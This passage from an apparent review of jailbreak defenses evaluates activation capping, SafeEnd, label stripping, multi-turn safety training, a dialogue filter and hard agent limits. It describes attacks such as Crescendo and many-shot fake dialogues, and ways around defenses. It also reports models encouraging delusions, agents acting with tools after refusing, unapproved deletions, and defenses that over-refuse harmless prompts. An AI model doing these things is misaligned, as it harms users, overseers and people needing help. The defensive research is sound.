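Activation capping is designed to limit how far a model drifts in total from its default character. Lu and colleagues built it on their Assistant Axis, which measures this distance in the model's representations. To find the normal range, they recorded where 912,000 responses fell on the axis, some in the default character and some in other roles. They tried four limits and chose the 25th percentile of these positions, which was close to the average for default responses.

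As the model writes, the software adjusts the representation of every token:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the representation, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the limit. If the limit is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. If the position is 12, nothing changes. Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

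Capping reduced harmful answers to single persona prompts by nearly 60%, but these prompts had originally worked at least 65% of the time, so about a quarter or more would still work. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall, and some rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the limit and the layers using the same tests that produced these results, which may make the results look slightly too good.

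The evidence on long conversations comes from replaying a few of them. With capping, Qwen no longer encouraged one simulated user's delusions or another's withdrawal from other people. Lu and colleagues reused the original user messages, so nobody tried to work around the cap.

Capping probably does little against Crescendo, because requests for explanations and instructions keep a model near the assistant end of the axis, where capping changes nothing. This design has the advantage of leaving most ordinary replies alone too. According to *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes another steering method, pushing representations in a fixed direction often harms ordinary use because the push is the same in every context.

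### One refusal after a long prompt

SafeEnd, described in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds one fixed example after the user's last message, just before the model replies. The example is a question about getting around security checks, followed by a short refusal. The method needs no access to the model's internals. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average success rate of four attacks on two sets of harmful goals from 77% to about 2%. The table shows how much the example's position mattered for one of those sets.

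| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot attacks that succeeded | Crescendo attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| End, after the user's question | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The example helped more in the middle of the context than at the start. Its position wouldn't matter if all evidence in the context counted equally, so this suggests that earlier text loses some of its influence. The much larger effect at the end may have another cause, because that is the only position where the refusal comes between the user's question and the model's reply.

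Chen and colleagues explain the effect by saying that the example pushes against the attack, moving the harmful question's representation back to where the model would refuse it. That can't be quite right for models like Llama, in which later text can't change the representation of earlier text. The example must instead affect the representation of the text after it, where the reply begins.

SafeEnd clearly lowers the success rate of many-shot attacks, but it may not slow the rise in that rate as attacks get longer. Without the defense, the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256, an increase of about 0.8 in log-odds. If SafeEnd lowered the log-odds by the same amount at every length, the success rate would still rise, from about 1.5% to 3.5%. The measured rates with SafeEnd stayed at or below 3.5%, which is as consistent with that rise as with no rise.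 A much longer attack might therefore still succeed.

With SafeEnd, needless refusals on Llama rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. On Qwen, they rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2% on the same tests. These tests use single prompts, so they don't show how SafeEnd would affect a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject.

The success rates of Crescendo and another adaptive attack, X-Teaming, fell to exactly 0% in all 16 combinations of attack, model and goal set, including one where Crescendo had succeeded every time against GPT-4o. These results are almost suspiciously uniform. A single automated judge scored them, and no attacker tried to get around the added example. An attacker who knew about the example could, for instance, tell the model in advance to disregard it.

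### Removing false labels and training on fake dialogues

Many-shot attacks often copy the labels that chat software uses to mark who wrote each message, so that the fake replies look like the model's own. A company hosting a model can remove these labels from user input, which forces the attacker to invent others. Ackerman and Panickssery tested removing the labels, both alone and together with their fine-tuning on many-shot attacks.

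On three sets of harmful questions, the original Llama model replied appropriately to between 54% and 79% of the longest attacks. Stripping the labels raised this to at least 99%. On a fourth set, where the fake replies insulted the user, stripping the labels raised appropriate replies from about 4% to only 27% or 46%, depending on the judge. Fine-tuning raised them to at least 97%.

Stripping labels slowed the rise on the three harmful sets but not on the insults. Fine-tuning stopped the rise on three of the four sets but only slowed it on the fourth, a set of harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would still start to work on that set at about 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, which is four times what this model can read but a quarter of GPT-4o's limit.

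Stripping may work less well on stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect it succeeded partly because their small model couldn't interpret the invented labels. Stripping also can't help in a live Crescendo conversation, where the model actually wrote the earlier replies.

The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original. But when two judges compared replies in long, ordinary conversations, they preferred the original's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried shifting the model's internal representations to help it distinguish its own text from the user's. This either had no effect or also disrupted ordinary use.

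### Training on multi-turn attacks

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on the same multi-turn attacks and harmless conversations. In their own method, the model assesses what the user wants, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. During training, a simple program rewards the final decision if it matches what the researchers already know about the conversation, so no judge is needed. A second version uses a judge and adds a third option, redirecting the user safely.

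The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on attacks from two collections not used in training, and its refusals of harmless prompts from two tests, XSTest and XSB. MTSA trains a model to prefer replies that keep later turns safe, and X-Boundary trains it to separate harmful from harmless representations.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Harmful replies, MHJ | Harmful replies, MultiBreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, XSB |
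|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7% | 76.2% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 64.4% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Boundary | 72.6% | 32.2% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| MTSA | 29.1% | 14.2% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
| Instructions to assess and decide, no training | 53.1% | 33.2% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Same instructions, with training | 24.8% | 2.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Training models on multi-turn attacks evidently helps them resist other attacks too, but the side effect, which Ma and colleagues call modest, is large. The best-defended model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. These prompts are chosen to trigger refusals, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

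Changes in log-odds give a rough idea of how much the model learned to distinguish attacks from harmless requests. Between the first and last rows, the log-odds of a harmful reply to the human attacks in MHJ fell by 2.4, while the log-odds of answering a harmless XSB prompt fell by 2.0. Much of the gain against human attacks may therefore come from a greater readiness to refuse anything that looks risky. On MultiBreak, the log-odds of a harmful reply fell by 4.9, so the model seems to have learned something more specific there than a general readiness to refuse.

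The human attacks weren't entirely new either, since two of the five attack types in the training data come from the same study as MHJ. All the attacks were fixed scripts, so they couldn't adapt after a refusal.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies multi-turn safety training to models that also read images. On an outside benchmark, its small model had a lower attack success rate at every dialogue length tested, but this doesn't necessarily mean the rate rose more slowly as dialogues got longer. The method in *TRACE* made models more resistant to multi-turn attacks by training on single requests, so a defense doesn't have to train on conversations.

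### Keeping a dialogue inside a safe region

In engineering, a control system can keep a machine within safe limits by blocking any command that would take it outside them. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply this idea to conversations. A small network turns each user message into a list of numbers, uₖ, and updates a summary of the conversation so far:

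xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

A second network predicts how a judge would rate the model's next reply. It subtracts the probability of the most likely safe rating from the probability of an unsafe one. If the result, plus a safety margin η, is zero or more, the system blocks the user's message before the model reads it.

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe under certain conditions. The proof considers the worst message a user could send at each turn and assumes the networks describe the conversation correctly. In use, the system checks only the message that arrives, and its networks are approximations learned from examples. The proof therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that a real chatbot will be safe.

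The table gives attack success rates before and after adding the filter, with η set to 0.001. ActorAttack spreads a harmful goal across innocent-looking questions, and Opposite-day is one of the tactics from the MHJ study.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% |
| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% |
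| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% |

The training conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the filter works on models other than the one that produced its training data. It also has some effect on attacks it wasn't trained on. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, ActorAttack succeeded against Llama-3-8B 17.5% of the time, down from 42.5% with no defense. A filter trained on ActorAttack had reduced the rate to 12% or 4%, depending on the margin.

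Crescendo kept a larger share of its successes than either of the other attacks on all three models in the table. This may be because the filter updates its summary only from the user's messages, while much of the harm in a Crescendo conversation is in the model's replies.

On XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, needless refusals rose only from 7.8% to 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. But the same setting cut the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 66.0% to 46.7%, because the filter blocked many ordinary questions that arrived without any earlier conversation. If blocked questions count as wrong, the filter must have blocked nearly three in ten of the questions the model would have answered correctly. A company that tested only dangerous-sounding prompts would miss most of this drop in usefulness. With no margin, the MMLU score was 64.5%,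 but Crescendo succeeded 36% of the time instead of 18%.

### Does reasoning help?

Conley and Chang found that Grok 4.1 Fast failed against 43.47% of multi-turn attacks with reasoning on and 88.30% with it off. For single prompts, the rates were 23.98% and 34.15%. Reasoning seems to have helped more in conversations, where it was associated with a fall of 2.3 in the log-odds of failure, compared with 0.5 for single prompts.

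The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because each version faced hundreds of attacks. But the test compared only one pair of versions, so it can't show how much the effect of reasoning varies from model to model. The two versions may also differ in other ways, since xAI may have given the reasoning version different safety training. And because the attacker adapted to each reply, they didn't face exactly the same conversations.

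Other comparisons give mixed results. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, o1, a reasoning model, resisted all three attacks better than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason before answering, did far better than either. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports attack success rates of 43% to 74% against the reasoning model o3-mini, depending on the type of harm. These are close to the rates for much older models with 6 or 7 billion parameters.

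Comparisons within one model are more informative because its developer and most of its training stay the same. In the hedge fund simulation, reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash identify the right goal but not return to it reliably. Ma and colleagues instructed models to assess the user's intent and decide before replying, which acts as a kind of brief reasoning. Without training, these instructions raised Qwen3-8B's average share of safe replies from 46% to about 71%. On Llama-3.1-8B, they raised it only from 60% to 66%, and the version with a third option made almost no difference.

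Ma and colleagues also trained Llama to assess the user's intent but not to write down a decision. This model did worse than the original against the human attacks. Thinking about a request evidently doesn't protect a model unless the conclusion affects the reply. A better test of reasoning would compare both settings on many models and include harmless conversations, because reasoning could make a model look safer just by making it refuse more often.

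### Limits outside an agent's control

When a model acts as an agent, the software around it can block an action even if the model has agreed to it. In the mug shop, the billing program could reject any invoice below the list price. The customer might still talk the model into all six concessions, but he would pay $204. A rule like this doesn't weaken as the conversation grows, because it doesn't use the conversation as input.

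A limit enforced by the billing program still depends on accurate facts. If the shop allows discounts on damaged mugs and the model decides which mugs are damaged, a customer can get around the rule by persuading the model that a mug is damaged. To prevent this, the billing program would have to check a stock record that the model can't edit.

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system of this kind for agents that act in the physical world. It turns safety rules into code and checks actions against what the agent has observed and done, independently of the user's prompt. Under role-play jailbreaks, agents carried out an average of 5.22% of the harmful instructions, and the checks added little running time. These attacks weren't gradual, so the result doesn't show how well the system handles harm spread over many permitted actions. To catch such harm, a rule has to apply to a total, such as the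 number of files deleted since the task began.

Fixed rules work well for things software can count or look up, such as prices, deletions and email recipients, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a reply to a distressed person is appropriate.

When a limit exists only as an instruction, the software can store the owner's exact words and restore them to the context after every compaction. This ended GLM-5.1's violations in the *Governance Decay* tests, but it prevented only a little over half of the unapproved deletions in the inbox experiment. Goal reminders in ordinary conversations had only a modest effect on drift. The model may still fail to follow a restored instruction, so actions that can't be undone also need a block.

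The software can also end a task when the model refuses. In the patient-record test, the program kept going after a refusal, and some models that had refused in words went on to use their tools. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving in at each turn, independently of the others. Over ten turns, it has a 65% chance of giving in at least once. If its first refusal ends the task, the chance is 10%. The software must also keep a record of the refusal, or the user can start the task again.

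No published study appears to have measured how well this works. It could make long tasks hard to finish, because a single needless refusal would end the task. If an agent needlessly refuses 1% of harmless steps, about 63% of harmless 100-step tasks would end early. A milder version would suspend only the tools that could do serious damage and ask the owner whether to continue.
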